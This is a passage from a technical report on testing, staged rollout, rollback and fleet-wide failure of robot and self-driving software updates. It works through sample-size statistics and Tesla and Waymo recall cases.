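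A simulator can also show when a policy gets worse during training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a toy-packing policy whose success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. Each version had only 16 to 27 test episodes.

### Learned world models

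Building a simulator for each new kitchen takes a lot of work. A world model avoids much of it by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movement. The policy then acts on the predicted images, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulator built on the video generator Veo with more than 1,600 real trials at Google DeepMind. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five tasks. It also revealed hazards that would be risky to look for with real people. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block, and a real robot did the same in a test with props. But the simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

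Several other groups report high correlations between simulated results and results on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *ProWorld* (2026) trained world models on failures as well as successes. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average correlation from 0.60 by adding supervision on physical states. *WorldComposer* (2026) used a conventional simulation with generated scenes.

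| Study | Basis of the comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies, 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 60 scenes per pair | 0.89 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | 1 policy under different scene changes | 0.86 |

The highest figure comes from an easier test than a release would require. In that study, the world model received the whole sequence of the robot's movements, so the policy never had to react to the predicted images.

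An independent benchmark, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), was much less favorable. It compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, using five policies on 20 two-armed tasks. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, and two models had negative correlations. The simulator's own results had a correlation of 0.94 between two runs, so chance explains little of the gap. The benchmark did not include the models from the table, which may be better. But one model it included, Ctrl-World, also did poorly in *ProWorld*'s test on real robots, with a correlation of 0.33.

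*WorldFailBench* found errors in world models that would matter when deciding whether to release a policy. It used 60 pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a small change made a policy much less reliable. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world models understated the effect. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement. The models also predicted failures at the wrong stage of the task. One policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of episodes, but one world model predicted grasp failures in only 6% and mostly placement failures instead.

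World models often overestimate how well a policy will perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, though it used only five real runs per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline model showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. The Veo model, by contrast, predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. An operator can correct for a consistent bias, but only after measuring it on real robots.

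High correlations are also easier to get when the policies vary widely in quality, but a release decision often compares two good ones. In *ProWorld*, the predicted success rate was about 0.82 times the real rate plus 10.5 points, so policies with real rates of 95% and 98% would score about 88% and 91%. If the real rates in such a study had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.95 would still leave typical prediction errors of about 7 points. A team could use such predictions to reject a bad policy, but not to choose between these two.

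### Closed courses and supervised trials

Schwall and colleagues list three basic types of testing at Waymo: simulation, closed courses and public roads. On a closed course, a real car can repeatedly approach a dummy pedestrian behind a parked van at the same speed. This shows whether the sensors, software and brakes work together. It shows little about how the public will behave, because the people on the course follow a script, and it covers only scenes that somebody thought to stage. The equivalent for a robot arm is a test cell with props.

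Supervised field trials are the first test in which ordinary surroundings respond to the candidate policy. They can reveal situations such as an unfamiliar type of counter or a driver who refuses to give way. But when a supervisor steps in, testers can't see what would have happened next, and rare events may not occur during the trial.

A larger trial can detect a smaller regression. Amazon's comparison of about 1.16 million picks per method could reliably detect a difference of around 0.1 percentage points, but few robot makers can run a trial that large before a release.

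### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In testing a policy, 120 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 2.5%. With 3,000 such trials, the limit falls to 0.1%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports two failures in 120 phone-packaging trials, so the failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Those trials also used only two robots. If results from the same robot have a correlation of just 0.02, the 120 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

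It takes more trials to compare two policies. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed for each policy is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a policy with a 98% success rate from one with a 95% rate takes roughly 590 trials of each. At four minutes per episode, that is about 79 robot-hours, or about 39 hours if two test robots share the work.

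Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed. If the better policy fixes 4% of cases and breaks 1%, about 430 pairs of trials are enough. This reduction disappears if the two policies fail independently.

When an operator picks the best of many candidates, the winner's score tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose ten candidates all succeed 95% of the time and each gets 120 trials. The highest score will average about 98%. The operator should therefore test the winner again on fresh trials before relying on its score.

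Road testing alone is far too slow for checking the rate of severe crashes. To show that a car has fewer than one severe crash per 10 million miles, a company would need 30 million miles without one. Strictly, the same software version would have to drive all those miles, since an update could change the rate.

#### Stopping early

If testers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look significant, the risk of a false alarm rises. With five equally spaced checks, each using the usual 5% threshold, it reaches about 14%. *Sequential tests* set their limits so that testers can check after every trial without this added risk.

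Suppose a 2% failure rate is acceptable and a 5% rate is not. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the score is

$$S = f \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} + s \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx 0.916f - 0.0311s.$$

The operator accepts the policy when $S$ falls to −2.94 and rejects it when $S$ reaches 2.94, which keeps the risk of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%. A policy with no failures passes after 95 trials, and a policy is rejected if it fails four times in the first 27. On average, the test takes about 220 trials if the true failure rate is 2% and about 160 if it is 5%. A test of fixed size with the same risks needs roughly 390.

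With 118 successes and two failures, the phone-packaging policy would score −1.84. The test would have to continue, and the policy would pass after 36 more successes in a row.

### Release reviews and safety cases

No single test covers everything, so the decision to release a policy has to draw on results from several. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. A developer might divide "The car handles pedestrians safely" into claims about detecting them, predicting their movements and braking in time. Each claim needs support from simulation, closed-course tests or road data. A reviewer can then see which claims have weak evidence.

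Waymo has published more about this process than most companies. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how the company divides "absence of unreasonable risk" into narrower questions. The questions about driving behavior take into account how severe a conflict could be and what role the Waymo car played in it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the readiness review, in which Waymo judges the risk that remains in a new deployment.

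Waymo uses each of its twelve acceptance criteria to guide the approval decision and to support its wider safety case. Waymo argues that no single metric or method can establish safety, in text quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). The criteria therefore combine measurements with expert judgment and also require monitoring for new risks. Approval is provisional in practice because, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company checks after release whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based the approval.

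Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an independent testing company, had reviewed its safety case program against industry standards and best practices. This scrutiny is useful, but an audit of the program does not show that every later release is safe. In a September 2026 update on its safety record, Waymo (2026) said that its driving system still goes through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. Outsiders can read the method and the fleet's crash statistics, but Waymo does not appear to publish the full test results behind each release. Some faults have reached its cars despite the testing.

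No maker of general-purpose robots appears to have published release criteria comparable to Waymo's. AGIBOT's 96-robot study gives success counts and confidence intervals for two robots kept out of training, and Google DeepMind has described its tests in detail. But both are research results, and neither sets a score that a policy must reach before customers receive it.

### Accepting only a policy that is no worse

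*Safe policy improvement* is a family of methods that replace the old policy only when there is strong evidence that the new one is at least as good. The usual requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $J$ is the success rate, $\zeta$ the loss the operator will tolerate and $\delta$ the accepted risk of being wrong. One version trains the candidate on part of the old policy's recordings and reweights the remaining episodes to estimate how the candidate would do. If the lower limit of the estimate is high enough, the candidate replaces the old policy. Otherwise nothing changes.

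For large robot policies, the limit is usually too loose to be useful. A simple version, for weights no larger than $b$, is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat{J} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With real trials of the candidate policy, $b = 1$, and a margin of one percentage point at $\delta = 0.05$ requires about 15,000 episodes. With recorded data and weights of up to 10, the same margin requires 1.5 million episodes. Over a four-minute task, the weights can reach billions. Even formulas that give tighter margins can't make up for movements missing from the recordings.

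Another version lets the new policy depart from the old one only where the data contain enough examples of the alternative action. This works when a robot has only a few hundred possible situations, because the examples in each can be counted. With camera images, hardly any situation occurs twice, so a network has to estimate which ones are similar, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

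Practical systems use simpler checks. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ROBO-COP, in which a language model directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model and some scripted movements. A candidate policy gets a trial period with the old policy as a backup. The system adopts the candidate only if the skills it was trained for have improved and neither overall success nor success on any previously learned skill has fallen by more than a set tolerance. The system doesn't check for regressions in skills with too few attempts.

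ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies in simulation. Its average success rate on ten tasks was 73.8%, compared with 64.8% when the policy never changed and 65.8% when the system retrained on a fixed schedule and released every version. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) likewise found that when an AI agent revised a robot's control code, dropping a regression check lowered test success.

Such a check still lets some regressions through. On the three tasks that the original VLA could already do alone, ROBO-COP succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the unchanged policy. It had adopted updates on two of those tasks, though the study does not show that the updates caused the drop. In the real-robot tests, the trial period was only ten episodes. If the old policy succeeds 40% of the time and a candidate needs at least four successes in ten episodes to pass, a candidate with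 a true success rate of 30% passes about 35% of the time. One that is as good as the old policy fails about 38% of the time.

Training can also discourage negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. These results are for image classification. To use the method on a robot policy, engineers would first need a reliable way to tell which of the old policy's movements were right.

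If the test allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten releases could lower the success rate by ten points without failing a check. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version prevents this, but when two policies both succeed 95% of the time, showing that one is no more than a point worse than the other takes about 5,900 trials of each.

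## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

A policy can pass every test before release and still have faults too rare to appear in a few hundred trials. Operators therefore often send a new version to a few machines and watch them before sending it to more. This *staged rollout* limits how many machines a fault can reach, but only if someone notices the fault before the rollout expands.

### From internal machines to the whole fleet

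Uber's engineers designed a staged rollout process for changes to the company's apps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example in which a new feature goes to 1% of users, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone, with one day per stage. Until the last stage, an equally large group keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as app crashes, using a sequential test. If the new version is significantly worse, the developers or the system can switch it off.

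A robot can hurt someone, so its operator needs an earlier stage and longer ones. A rollout could run as follows:

1. Internal machines. The company's own robots run the new version for several days. Staff check that it installs, restarts and reads every sensor, and they are more likely than customers to report something odd.
2. A small group. About 1% of customers' robots switch over, and a similar group stays on the old version for comparison.
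3. Wider groups. The share grows to 5%, 20% and 50%. Each step requires a minimum number of working hours, because robots that stand idle over a holiday have tested nothing.
4. The whole fleet. The remaining robots switch over, and each keeps a copy of the old version.

The operator should write the stop rules before the first stage, because people who have worked on a release for months will otherwise find it easy to explain away bad episodes. A single injury, or a contact above a set force, should halt the rollout regardless of the success rate. For ordinary measures, such as interventions per hour, the rule needs a threshold and a measurement period. A robot whose software crashes may send no report, so any robot that stops reporting should count as a possible failure until someone has checked it. The rules also need to cover robots that already have the new version, since stopping further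 installations leaves it running on them.

Many bad episodes may come from one machine. For example, a robot with a worn gripper could drop twenty packages in a day. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in user data, where treating one user's repeated sessions as independent raised the false-alarm rate. They correct for this by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changes when they leave out each group in turn.

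### Choosing which machines go first

Picking individual robots at random for an update works well if they work alone, but in a warehouse they share aisles. If the new version brakes more often, robots on the old version queue behind it, both groups slow down, and the problem doesn't show up when the groups are compared. Updating whole sites together avoids this, but 3,000 robots at 40 sites then give only 40 units to compare, and the sites differ.

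An operator can also start with easy conditions, such as dry daylight for a delivery robot, but the evidence then covers only those conditions. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes autonomous vehicles that start in one city and send back data on the situations they encounter. When they move to new cities, the manufacturer's estimate of how often each situation occurs still fits only the first city.

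If 5% of a fleet's robots have an older gripper, a random group of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them, so the operator should also deliberately include some robots with each type of hardware. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) listed gradual updates and control of diversity across a fleet as an open problem, at a time when few manufacturers had many autonomous systems in use.

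The new-version group and the comparison group should be equal in size throughout the rollout. Suppose each of 1,000 robots does one job a day, and both versions succeed 98% of the time on Monday and 90% on a busy Tuesday. If 10 robots run the new version on Monday and 500 on Tuesday, its success rate over the two days is 90.2%. The old version, with 990 robots on Monday and 500 on Tuesday, gets 95.3%. The new version looks five points worse although the two are equally good. Zhao and colleagues keep the groups equal to avoid this problem, which is a form of Simpson's paradox.

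### How long a rare fault stays hidden

Take a fleet of 3,000 robots that each work 10 hours a day, and a new version with a fault that occurs once per 10,000 robot-hours. The whole fleet works 30,000 hours a day, so the fault appears about three times a day. A 1% group works 300 hours a day and would see it about once a month. The chance that this group sees the fault at least once in $d$ days is

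$$P = 1 - e^{-300d/10{,}000},$$

which reaches 95% after about 100 days. The last column below assumes one day per stage, as in Uber's example.

| Share of fleet | Robots | Days for a 95% chance at this size | Chance that the fault has appeared by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 3% |
| 5% | 150 | 20 | 16% |
| 20% | 600 | 5 | 54% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2 | 90% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 1 | 99% |

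On the one-day schedule, there is a 46% chance that half the fleet gets the new version before the fault has appeared once. Staff also have to recognize the fault when it appears, and if they notice only one occurrence in ten, the 1% group needs about 1,000 days.

The fault first occurs after an average of 10,000 robot-hours whatever the size of the group. A small group doesn't prevent that first occurrence, but it reduces the number that follow before engineers stop the version. If they need a day to investigate and stop it, the fault will occur about three more times in a full fleet and almost certainly not at all in a 1% group. Staging works much better for frequent faults. If a new version makes every robot drop its load on restarting, 30 robots will reveal that on the first morning.

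Counting near misses can shorten the wait. Suppose the rare fault is a collision, and the new version has 50 near misses, such as emergency stops very close to a person, for each collision, or one near miss every 200 hours. If the old version had one every 400 hours, a 1% group should have about 9 in 12 days at the old rate and 18 at the new one. A rule that halts the rollout at 15 near misses would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch the faulty version about 79% of the time. The operator waits 12 days instead of 100 but is less likely to catch the fault. This works only if near misses and collisions rise together, and they might not, because a policy that hesitates less might make fewer emergency stops and hit more people.

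Targeted tests are faster still when engineers can guess the conditions that trigger a fault. Suppose the fault appears only when a robot wakes from sleep while holding something. A robot wakes this way once per 1,000 hours, and the fault follows one time in ten. One robot could repeat the situation 29 times in an afternoon, which would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Waking is a sensible thing to test because both Tesla faults described below appeared as cars woke up.

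### The rear camera recall of 2026

Tesla began sending out software version 2026.8.6 on April 2, 2026. Apps that track the software on participating owners' cars roughly show its spread. Tesla Info's *Tesla Software Release 2026.8.6* (2026) reported it on 0.62% of tracked cars that day. Destination Charged's *Software version 2026.8.6 formalizes Tesla’s retreat from the Autopilot name* (2026), which used a different tracker, reported about 19.6% by April 10.

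Tesla described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. For up to 11 seconds after an affected car powered up, its cameras could fail to send images to the display computer. A driver who shifted into reverse during that time saw a blank screen, which broke the US rule on rear visibility. Transport Canada (2026), which published its own recall notice, requires the image to appear within two seconds of shifting into reverse.

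On April 10, Tesla's firmware engineers learned that an engineering vehicle had shown the delay, and the company halted the release the same day. On April 11, it began sending out a corrected version, 2026.8.6.1. Engineers then spent two weeks working out which cars the fault affected, and on April 27 Tesla decided it had to issue a recall, although the repair was already under way. The recall covered 218,868 cars, all with Hardware 3, an older onboard computer. By the time of the filing, more than 99.92% had installed the fix, leaving at most about 175 cars without it. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, but no collisions, injuries or deaths.

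This was a software fault, not a learned behavior. The filing attributes it to a configuration that blocked the camera images but does not explain how that configuration got into the release. Tesla Magz's *Tesla puts 2026.8.6 on hold due to HW3 bugs* also collected owners' complaints that the same version made cars drift within their lane. The recall does not cover those complaints, and no public evidence links them to training.

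Tesla took eight days to find the fault, while the version reached a large number of cars, and then one day to start the repair. The fast repair helped as much as it did because an engineering vehicle happened to reveal the problem before the release was complete. The early group included the right hardware, since Tesla Info saw the version on Hardware 3 cars on the first day. Tesla probably missed the fault at first because few people reported a screen that stayed blank for a few seconds. The 29 claims and reports amount to one for every 7,500 cars. At that rate, an early group of 2,000 affected cars would produce no report about 77% of the time. If cars automatically measured the time between the shift into reverse and the first image, the same group would probably reveal the fault within a day.

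### Going back to the old version

Tesla corrected the camera fault with newer software, but in October 2021 it had to roll back an update, beta 10.3 of Full Self-Driving. It had released the beta to a limited group of early-access customers late on Saturday, October 23. Before that release, internal testing had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, according to a post by Elon Musk that NDTV (2021) quoted. In the post, Musk did not say whether retraining was the cause.

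The next morning, customers reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla said that within hours it canceled pending installations, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, and returned some cars to earlier software. By the evening, engineers had reproduced the fault. They tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 possibly related customer reports from a group of 11,728 cars and knew of no crashes.

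The fault appeared when a car woke from a mode in which one of its two chips had been asleep. The chips could lose contact, which made the neural networks that process video run irregularly and calculate wrong speeds for other vehicles. The cause was a communication error, not something the networks had learned.

Musk announced a return to version 10.2, but the replacement software Tesla sent to cars did not contain the beta at all, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 10.3.1 to address issues in 10.3*, so some owners temporarily lost the feature. Switching off emergency braking stopped the false alarms but also removed a real protection until the fix arrived.

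Rollback is easier if each machine stores two copies of its software. The robot runs one copy while the update replaces the other. It checks the new copy, waits until it is parked with an empty gripper, and restarts from the new copy. If the restart or a self-test fails, the robot returns to the old copy, even without a network connection. For a large policy, the second copy takes up several more gigabytes.

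A self-test can catch an update that won't start, but probably not one that makes a robot grip badly. The operator has to send an instruction to roll back that kind of update, and a robot that has gone offline will keep running the faulty version. The operator could require robots to renew their permission to use a new version every few days, but then a network outage might return a robot that was working well to the old one. Even among cars that connect regularly, a few get updates late. Four days after Tesla began sending out the 2021 fix, 17 cars still lacked it, according to its first filing with NHTSA. In the 2026 recall, Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* told owners to book a service appointment if the update repeatedly failed to install.

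Sometimes the old version is the more dangerous one:

- The update may have fixed a serious fault or a security hole, which rollback would bring back.
- A technician may have fitted a new gripper since the update, and the old policy may squeeze too hard with it.
- Other software on the machine may depend on the new version. A car maker that takes back a brake update, for example, may have to take back software in other control units too.

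An operator can lower the robot's speed, switch off one skill or stop the robot while engineers prepare a correction. Stopping is safe for a warehouse arm but less safe for a car in a tunnel.

### Signed updates and the Uptane design

An attacker who can send software to a fleet can control every machine in it, so robots and cars should install only signed updates. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash, which will not match the signed one if anyone has changed the file.

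*Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a dilemma about where to keep the secret keys. If they are on an online server, the maker can choose updates for each car on demand and quickly withdraw a bad one, but someone who breaks into the server can sign anything. Keys that stay offline are much harder to steal but too slow to use in an emergency. Uptane, a standard for car updates, combines the two:

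- The *image repository* holds the software and a list of everything the maker has approved, signed with offline keys.
- The *director repository* uses online keys and an inventory of vehicles to choose which approved software each car should install.

A car that runs the full check installs a file only if both repositories agree. An attacker who takes over the director therefore can't add malicious software, and the maker can still immediately stop offering a faulty version. Uptane also splits signing into four roles, which cover the keys, the individual files, the set of files released together, and whether anything new is available, so one stolen key does not necessarily compromise the whole system. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) checked Uptane using formal verification and warn that flaws in the design could let someone tamper with updates or keep cars from installing them.

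Old software still has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to install an earlier version with a known security hole. Many devices therefore reject lower version numbers, but this also blocks legitimate rollbacks. The maker can still roll back by signing the old software again under a higher version number.

A signature shows who approved the software, not whether it works. Tesla itself released both of the faulty versions described above.

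### A gate for updates every 50 training steps

Research fleets skip most of these precautions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the robots received an untested policy every 50 training steps. In a profiled run, 99% of policy updates arrived within 55 seconds.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate for software agents that repeatedly modify themselves. The gate freezes each candidate update and tests it on fresh cases not used to build it. Compared with a fixed reference version, the candidate must clearly improve on a main goal and lose no more than a set amount on any protected ability. It must also stay within hard limits that no score can offset, and then pass a small trial release. Lonkar checked the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the gate on a real agent.

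Physical trials would make this gate slow for robots. If each test runs the candidate and the reference on the same case, the score difference lies between −1 and 1. With the type of bound that Lonkar uses, measuring the average difference to within a margin $m$, with a risk $\alpha$ of being wrong, takes

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

pairs of episodes. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% risk, that is about 2,400 pairs. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots completed 1,604 episodes in eight hours, so testing one candidate would occupy the whole fleet for about 24 hours.

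Every test is another chance to accept a bad policy, so repeated testing raises the total risk. One way to keep that total at 5% is to allow candidate number $j$ a risk of $0.05/(j(j+1))$. The hundredth candidate would then need about 9,800 pairs.

It would be more practical to keep sending rapid updates to supervised practice robots and give customers' robots only an occasional frozen version that has gone through full testing and a staged rollout. Quick checks could still protect the practice robots from the worst versions. Software can run each candidate on stored recordings to check that its movements stay within speed limits, and separate code on the robot can enforce force limits that policy updates cannot change. One robot can also try each candidate for ten episodes first. This would probably catch a policy that fails half the time, which has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all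 ten, but it could easily miss one that fails 10% of the time, which has a 35% chance.

Ten four-minute episodes take 40 minutes, so this check would slow updates considerably. That may not harm learning much, since updating every 500 training steps worked better than updating every 100 in *Learning from Fleet Experience*.

Rollback also has to include the central learner, which would otherwise keep training from the faulty weights and send out the result. This requires saved copies of the learner's state and a record of which data it had used. Wang and colleagues' system already keeps numbered snapshots of the training data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies running on cloud servers sent movements to the 96 robots, and each reply included the policy version that produced it. An operator with that design could match a fault to a version and roll back by changing only the servers'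 copies. However, as Lonkar points out, restoring old software does not undo what the new software has already done.

An automatic gate would also have to distinguish a bad policy from ordinary breakdowns. In the 96-robot session, low batteries, lost connections and similar faults interrupted one robot or another about every 22 minutes. A rule that halted updates after any interruption would have stopped the session almost continuously. The gate would therefore have to account for the usual rate of each kind of fault and compare robots running different versions over the same period.

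## Fleet-wide regressions and correlated failures

Low batteries and worn grippers usually stop one robot at a time, but a fault in a shared policy can stop many on the same day, even when the fleet's average number of failures stays the same. A company that plans for the average day will then have too few technicians, tow trucks or remote operators.

### How a small correlation changes the worst day

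Take $N$ robots that each fail on a given day with probability $p$. The outcome for one robot, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of the fleet's total is the sum of these individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of robots. There are $N(N-1)$ such pairs, and if the failures of any two robots have correlation $r$, each pair adds $r\,p(1-p)$. The number of failures $X$ therefore has variance

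$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\,r\big].$$

With 3,000 robots and $p = 0.001$, the fleet averages 3 failures a day whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is 1.7 if the robots fail independently and 9.6 if $r = 0.01$. Such a small pairwise correlation has a large effect because each robot is correlated with 2,999 others. It also means that if one robot fails, any other given robot has about a 1.1% chance of failing that day, instead of 0.1%.

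The standard deviation does not show how bad the worst day is. One fleet might average 2 failures on 99 days out of 100 and 97 on the remaining day. Another might average 2.7 failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and about 300 on the remaining day. Both fleets average 3 failures a day and have a correlation of 0.01. The second has about a 69% chance of going a year without a bad day, so a quiet year is weak evidence that a fleet is safe from such days.

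If robots fail independently, the number of failures per day becomes more predictable relative to its average as the fleet grows. A fleet of 20,000 would average 20 failures a day with a standard deviation of 4.5. With $r = 0.01$, the standard deviation would be 63, about three times the average, as it was with 3,000 robots.

### A school-bus fault that arrived with an update

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, a sign that swings from the side of the bus. In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

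Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new version released on August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly judge that a waiting Waymo car was blocking a school bus, and the car would then move out of the way by driving past the bus. This regression arose from how the existing, unchanged features responded to the new predictions, so a test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it.

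Waymo had deployed the version broadly by mid-September. The first known event came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company connected it to the fault only later. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between November 5 and 17. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

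The citations came between September 25 and November 14, or about one every four days across the whole fleet. At that rate, an early group of 1% of the cars would have gone more than a year before receiving one. Citations undercount the events, since somebody has to record the car and report it, but they were rare enough that a staged rollout could have missed the fault.

The US regulator, NHTSA, drew the opposite inference, from one event to many. It opened its investigation in October after a single incident in Atlanta. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. This reasoning is much stronger for a fleet than for human drivers, because one person driving past a school bus is little evidence that another will.

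Waymo did not state in the filing whether it had retrained the prediction component on field data. The new method could have been a retrained network, a different network design or hand-written code. The case therefore shows that a shared update can spread a fault across a fleet, but not that fleet learning caused this fault.

### Incidents after the fix

Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo's changes. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents in total, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts three months before the August release, so some of its incidents may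 have had another cause.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that Waymo's cars were doing far worse than human drivers. Counts of violations cannot settle whether this is true, because the comparison also depends on how many stopped school buses each group meets and how many violations go unrecorded.

WIRED reported that Waymo and the Austin school district held a data-collection day in December. More recordings of school buses might help a car recognize their signals, but they would do less to fix the fault in the recall, where the car had already stopped for the bus and then prioritized getting out of its way.

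The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event on January 12, 2026 that had yet another cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Correcting the prediction software would not have prevented this.

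On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo reported completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

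A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it didn't make things worse, because the period after it was longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the November rollout, and another 15 passed before March. If the incidents had continued at the same weekly rate until March and then stopped, about 65% of them would have come after the fix. If the rate had halved after the fix, the share would have been just under half. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

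### Several cars in one closed lane

Incidents caused by the school-bus fault were spread across several cities and weeks, while Waymo's failures around freeway construction came in clusters, with several cars making the same kind of mistake on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
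| April 19 | 5 | Did the same |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| November 5 | 3 | Entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had improved its handling of planned closures, then did so again on May 19. It attributed the fault to software that failed to recognize construction zones, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. On June 8, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began sending out the new software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29.

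The affected software dates back to March 2022, so this looks more like a weakness shared by many versions than a regression. Waymo did not attribute it to training on field data. The weakness remained even though the company had driven on California's freeways for years before it began carrying paying passengers on them in November 2025, as Paoletto noted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

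The spring dates give a very rough estimate of the correlation. The 13 events that Waymo dated all fell on three of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The variance of the daily count is about five times its average, which in a fleet of 3,871 corresponds to a correlation of $r \approx 0.001$. The true figure could be quite different, because Waymo also mentioned events without giving dates and its freeway driving was restricted for part of the period. Even a correlation this small would make any other given car about 14 times as likely to fail on a day when one had already failed.

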